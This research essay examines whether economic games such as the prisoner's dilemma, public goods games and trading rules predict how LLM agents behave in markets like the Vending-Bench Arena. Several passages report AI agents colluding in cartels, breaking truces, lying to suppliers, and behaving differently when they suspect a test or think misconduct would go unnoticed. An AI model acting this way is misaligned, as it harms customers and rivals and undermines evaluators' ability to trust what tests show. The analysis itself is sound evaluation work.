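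A player in a stylized game usually tries to earn points, but a seller in the Vending-Bench Arena also has to beat rivals. A web page titled *Andon Labs* quotes Arena instructions that threaten to shut down all but the most profitable agents. The quoted instructions come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

If two players in the prisoner's dilemma care only about the difference between their scores, A's payoff becomes A's points minus B's, and B's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign.

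| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| A defects | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both worth zero, so the players gain nothing by cooperating with each other. A scores 3 points more by defecting, whatever B does.

Repeating the game, even forever, doesn't give the players a reason to cooperate. A player who defects in every round gains 0 or 3 points on its opponent each time, so it can never fall behind. Each player can therefore guarantee itself at least zero, and because one player's lead is the other's deficit, neither can get more than zero in equilibrium. If both plan to cooperate, A can defect, take a 3-point lead and keep defecting. B can't win the lead back, so it has no threat that could make A cooperate.

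When three sellers compete, two of them can gain by helping each other against the third. Suppose one seller can do another a favour, such as sharing cheap stock, that costs the giver $1 and is worth $3 to the receiver. Each seller cares about how far its profit is above the other two sellers' average profit.

| What happens | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit | A's lead over the average rival |
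|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap favours | $2 | $2 | $0 | $1.00 |
| B helps A, who does nothing in return | $3 | −$1 | $0 | $3.50 |
| Each seller gives and receives one favour | $2 | $2 | $2 | $0 |

If cheating ends the favours for good, A does at least as well by continuing to swap them when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.50, which means the discount factor δ must be about 0.71 or more. If A cared only about its own profit, a δ of one third would be enough. So two sellers in a race can cooperate, but it's harder, and they gain only by leaving somebody out, because a truce that helps all three equally doesn't put any of them ahead. If only first place counts, even A and B have a reason to betray each other before the end.

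GPT-5.6 Sol broke its July price floor with the other two sellers as soon as they had agreed to it. A seller in a race would do this, but so would one that only wanted a day of easy sales. Opus 4.6 also had instructions to do whatever it takes, according to a Sky News story reposted by Radio Royal, so its cartel may have come from this permission rather than from the race. Goals can matter, since Erlei and Meub almost eliminated fraud by telling experts to value fairness or efficiency, but the effect of the race itself is still a conjecture. Andon Labs could test it by running the same models with instructions to earn as much as possible, whatever the others earn.

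### The same game with other numbers or in another language

Equilibrium theory predicts that multiplying every payoff in a game by ten won't affect play, because it doesn't change which move is best or how patient the players must be to keep cooperating. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* with FAIRGAME, a program that runs the same game with different models, languages and instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size.

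GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank. Mistral Large did the opposite, and Haiku showed no clear pattern. This makes it hard to predict a market from one payoff table, because stakes vary so much between markets. The median price in Project Deal was $12, while the average payment in Zhu and colleagues' haggling games was more than $1.2 million.

Confusion may explain some of this effect. Huynh and colleagues introduce the numbers in their table as payoffs but analyse them as penalties, and which option is cooperative depends on whether players want high or low numbers. They suspect that Haiku misunderstood the smallest numbers in Vietnamese and tried to increase its penalties.

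They also ran a public goods game with three players. Each player either contributed 10 to a shared fund or kept it. The game multiplied the fund by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally, so a contributor got back 3.67, 6.67 or 9.67 of its own 10. Players contributed more when they got more of their contribution back, as we would expect, but they also contributed more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points among agents told to be cooperative. GPT-4o had the largest gap between languages, and Mistral Large had almost none.

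This is good evidence that translation can change a score, but we can't be sure which language makes models cooperate more. In the main text, Vietnamese is among the languages with the most unconditional defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the appendix it has the most unconditional cooperation and English has the most defection. The public goods averages also come from only six to ten runs per model.

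Even the order of names in the prompt may affect how an agent plays. The agent labeled "Agent 1" defected unconditionally more often than "Agent 2", although both had the same payoffs. A marketplace has no obvious equivalent of being Agent 1, so a researcher would have to average over both positions to get a useful score.

### Five trading rules for the same traders

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that context matters, because it kept the traders and payoffs the same and changed only the rules of exchange. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. Three trades produce the largest possible surplus, (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120.

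The five rules were:

- Call market: everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- Posted offers: sellers set fixed prices, and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- Posted bids: buyers set fixed prices, and each seller accepts one or passes.
- Continuous double auction: traders arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass.
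- Bilateral bargaining: the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each names one price. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for every combination of model and rule. The table shows the percentage of the possible surplus that the traders achieved.

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
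|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Of the four models, Gemini came first in the call market and last in the continuous double auction. These two markets differ much less from each other than a prisoner's dilemma does from a shop.

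The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers got 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that set the prices gave away most of the gains, perhaps to make sure that someone would accept. If we saw the results under only one rule, we might conclude that these models are generous sellers or generous buyers, depending on the rule.

Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs, and the percentages measure how well the agents found trades, not whether they would sacrifice anything for one another. The rules could affect honesty less or more than they affected finding trades. But the results under the best and worst rules differed by 32 percentage points with the same models and payoffs, so a change of goal or a newer model can't explain the difference.

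### Reasoning that stops at the same depth

A player can also reason too few steps ahead. In a guessing game called the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess 33.3. One who expects others to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and so on down to the Nash equilibrium of 0. Economists call the number of these steps a player's level, or k. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. In the original experiment, people's guesses averaged about 37.

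*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models mostly guessed lower numbers, which suggests more steps of reasoning. But the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. This number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the range instead of the middle.

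Teo also ran a ten-round public goods game in which four players each received 20 tokens per round. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24, depending on model size. Teo concludes that the models choose a contribution level for the type of game and keep to it, without updating their beliefs about the other players. The contributions alone don't show this, because people often give less in response to free-riding, and when identical models all keep contributing, there is little free-riding to respond to.

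Teo's test of the final round is more convincing. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, so it responded to the type of game. But when Teo told it the final round had arrived, it still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models asked to judge a game sometimes simulated how it would go, but more often relied on analogies or tried to calculate the expected payoff.

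Agents that reason to a fixed depth can look far less reliable in a short game than they would be in a long market. Suppose a level-0 seller keeps a truce to the end. A level-1 seller does best by breaking it on the last day, a level-2 seller expects this and breaks it a day earlier, and a level-k seller breaks it with k days left. At level 3, the truce fails for three rounds of a ten-round game, or 30% of the time, but for only three days of a 365-day year, or less than 1%. However, an agent that never updates its view of a rival could keep trusting one that has already cheated it.

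The evidence for fixed depth comes from one older family of models, Qwen2.5, and current models may reason quite differently. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games, and models did defect in the last round when they knew it was the last. Teo suggests that only larger models have this ability. The role of fixed depth in the Arena is speculation, and it can't explain why Sol undercut the July price floor immediately instead of waiting until near the end of the year.

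### More messages and more chances

Every player in a matrix game makes one move per round, but in a market an active agent can contact ten rivals while a passive one contacts none. The active agent therefore has more chances to propose a deal and to deceive someone.

Claude Fable 5, for example, sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Suppose that the ratio was the same in Andon Labs' internal simulations, where Opus 4.8 formed a cartel in a third of its runs. An equally collusive agent that sent six times as many messages would form one with probability

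1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91

This is more than the 75% that Fable 5 reached, so greater activity could explain the difference in cartels even if Fable 5 were no more willing to collude. But the calculation unrealistically treats each message as an independent chance, when a rival that has refused five times will probably refuse again. A larger share of Fable 5's messages were also about coordination, so greater activity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Giving each agent the same limited number of emails would separate activity from willingness much better than adjusting the counts afterwards.

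Capability could have a similar effect, because an agent needs some business skill to see that an agreement or a lie would be profitable. In his talk, Petersson linked Opus 4.8's poor results to Anthropic's removal of training meant to develop business skills. Opus 4.8 also deceived suppliers and rivals less than earlier Claude models did. The removed training might have taught both the skill and the deception, but this is still a conjecture because successive models differ in many other ways.

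### Models that suspect a test

A game is easy to recognise as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises research by Needham and colleagues on the clues models use to tell tests from normal use, which include words typical of evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. Most stylized games contain at least one of these. In their public goods prompt, Huynh and colleagues tell players that they are in a public goods game, then ask them in the section on messages to talk as if the consequences were real.

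Models sometimes say they suspect a test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when someone was evaluating it. Anthropic then investigated whether this changed its behaviour by using steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs, to make Sonnet 4.5 less likely to express awareness of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made the model more likely to misbehave in some honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt it. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have improved its behaviour, although steering may have changed more than the suspicion.

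In business simulations, the same suspicion that the situation isn't real can make a model behave worse. Andon Labs' researchers thought that Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and that this was one reason for its ruthless behaviour. They found that the suspicion affected Opus 4.8 in both directions. The model could sometimes excuse collusion because no real person would suffer, but at other times it worried about being punished in the simulation.

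The difference may depend on what a model thinks the test measures. A model may conclude that a honeypot tests its honesty, but that only the final balance counts in a vending simulation. If so, we can't correct game scores by assuming that models always behave better, or always worse, when they suspect a test.

Models may also avoid misconduct that is easy to detect. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could notice an action than on how much harm it does. If so, a matrix game would overstate how honest a model is as a seller, because the researcher sees every move in the game, while a seller can hide a lie among thousands of emails.

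It is hard to measure how common these suspicions are. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models very rarely mentioned a test in its tasks, but a model can suspect one without writing it down. Petersson says that to make simulations more convincing, Andon Labs copies the full history of a real business and continues it in simulation, so the agent starts with genuine emails and sales. He reports that this greatly reduced the signs of suspicion, especially in the first few turns. During his talk, he asked an agent in a copy of the San Francisco store whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running a real store, though this doesn't prove that it had no suspicion.

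There is fairly good evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour in safety tests. If agents behave differently in a cooperation game and a market, we don't know how much of the difference these beliefs explain.

### Acting for someone else

An agent in a game usually plays for itself, while an agent in a market has a principal whose money it can lose. A simple formula shows how this could change its choices even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose that an agent values an outcome at

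payoff to its own side + w × payoff to the other side

where w is the weight it gives to the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. The agent therefore cooperates if 2w is greater than 1, or w is greater than 0.5. Taking a dollar off a price costs one side exactly what the other gains, so the agent does this only if w is greater than 1.

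An agent with a weight w of 0.7 would cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma but never offer a discount in the market. The same attitude produces both choices, so the difference between them doesn't show that the market changed the agent's character. In the race described earlier, w is −1, because each player counts the other's gain as an equal loss.

Having a principal could raise or lower the weight w. An agent that acts to protect its owner's money might lower w from 0.7 to 0.35, which would end its cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma. A model trained to be helpful might instead focus on pleasing the customer and raise w above 1. Claudius's discounts in Anthropic's office shop look more like the second case.

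But Project Vend is an ambiguous example of acting for somebody else. The money belonged to others, yet Anthropic told the agent, "You are the owner of a vending machine." In Project Deal, the agents knew that they represented particular people, but there were no agents trading for themselves to compare them with. Neither trial shows whether agents behave differently when they act for someone else. Researchers could test this cheaply by running the same dictator game twice, once with the model's own points and once with a client's money.

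### How much of the gap could be noise

Even if a game measured exactly the right thing, its scores would match market results imperfectly because both contain luck. Statisticians call the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between models its reliability. A reliability of 1 means no luck, and 0 means nothing but luck. On average,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the market)

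Unreliable measures can make a fairly strong link between games and markets look weak. Suppose the true correlation between cooperation in a game and honesty in a market is 0.6. If the game measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the market measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38.

Running the market more often helps, because good and bad luck cancel out. If one run has reliability r, the average of n runs has reliability

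n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The invented figures below assume that r is one sixth, which gives the market a reliability of 0.5 after five runs.

| Market runs per model | Reliability of the market average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Andon Labs averages five runs for its main Vending-Bench 2 score, and the Arena rounds from June to September had four to six runs. At a correlation of 0.38, two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order in the game and the market about 62% of the time, if scores follow a normal distribution. Without noise, this would be 70%. A study would need about 52 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38 at the 5% significance level, and each of those Arena rounds included three models. An Arena round that reverses a game's ranking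 is therefore very weak evidence against the game.

Real businesses are even harder to judge. Petersson points out that Andon Labs can't open dozens of identical radio stations to see how often something happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the company's café in Stockholm while newspapers were writing about its opening, and lost 6,000 (he doesn't state the currency) over a few months. GPT-5.5 took over later and seemed to do better. With one café and one change of manager, we can't separate the model's effect from the effects of the season and the publicity.

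Noise can't fully explain why game scores and market outcomes differ. It makes a correlation look smaller, but it doesn't make every model trade less efficiently under one rule than another, or make agents defect more in one language. It also matters less when the true correlation is weak. The average correlation between people's choices in games and in the field was 0.14, and correcting for noise with the same invented reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 would raise it to only about 0.22.

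### Disposition or context

Some of these causes suggest that games measure a real disposition that is hard to see in market outcomes. Others suggest that agents have little disposition to measure, because the situation produces most of their behaviour.

Andon Labs has good evidence that models behave differently in the same situation. A listener asked a radio station run by Gemini to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. Andon Labs then gave four models the station's history up to that point and the same request, 25 times each. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. But the request tests judgment about harm, not willingness to share money or keep a promise.

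The models' relative performance was also somewhat consistent across trading rules in Chupilkin's markets. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all five rules, and Sonnet 4.5 came last under four. This would be unexpected if performance depended only on the situation.

Other models behaved very differently depending on the situation. In BazaarBench, instructions to exploit others made GPT-5.4 cheat about four times as often, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Opus 5 had a low deception rate in Anthropic's tests but broke truces in the Arena. But theory-of-mind prompts changed play only slightly in Kumar and colleagues' games, and requests for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect in Project Deal.

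We estimate that the trading rule explains about 32% of the variation in efficiency across Chupilkin's 20 market results, and the model explains about 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular combinations of model and rule, such as Gemini's poor results in the continuous double auction, and from chance. These estimates cover only four models and don't measure honesty, for which the shares could be very different.

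The evidence suggests that context explains the models' behaviour better than a general disposition to cooperate does. If markets only hid such a disposition, the models should rank in roughly the same order when the rules change, but Gemini's rank changed. Models also seem to differ in how they respond to a particular kind of situation, since the same instruction to exploit others changed GPT-5.4's behaviour far more than GPT-5.5's. A game could still measure that difference if it reproduced the temptation the agent will face, but an average over several unrelated games would probably miss it.
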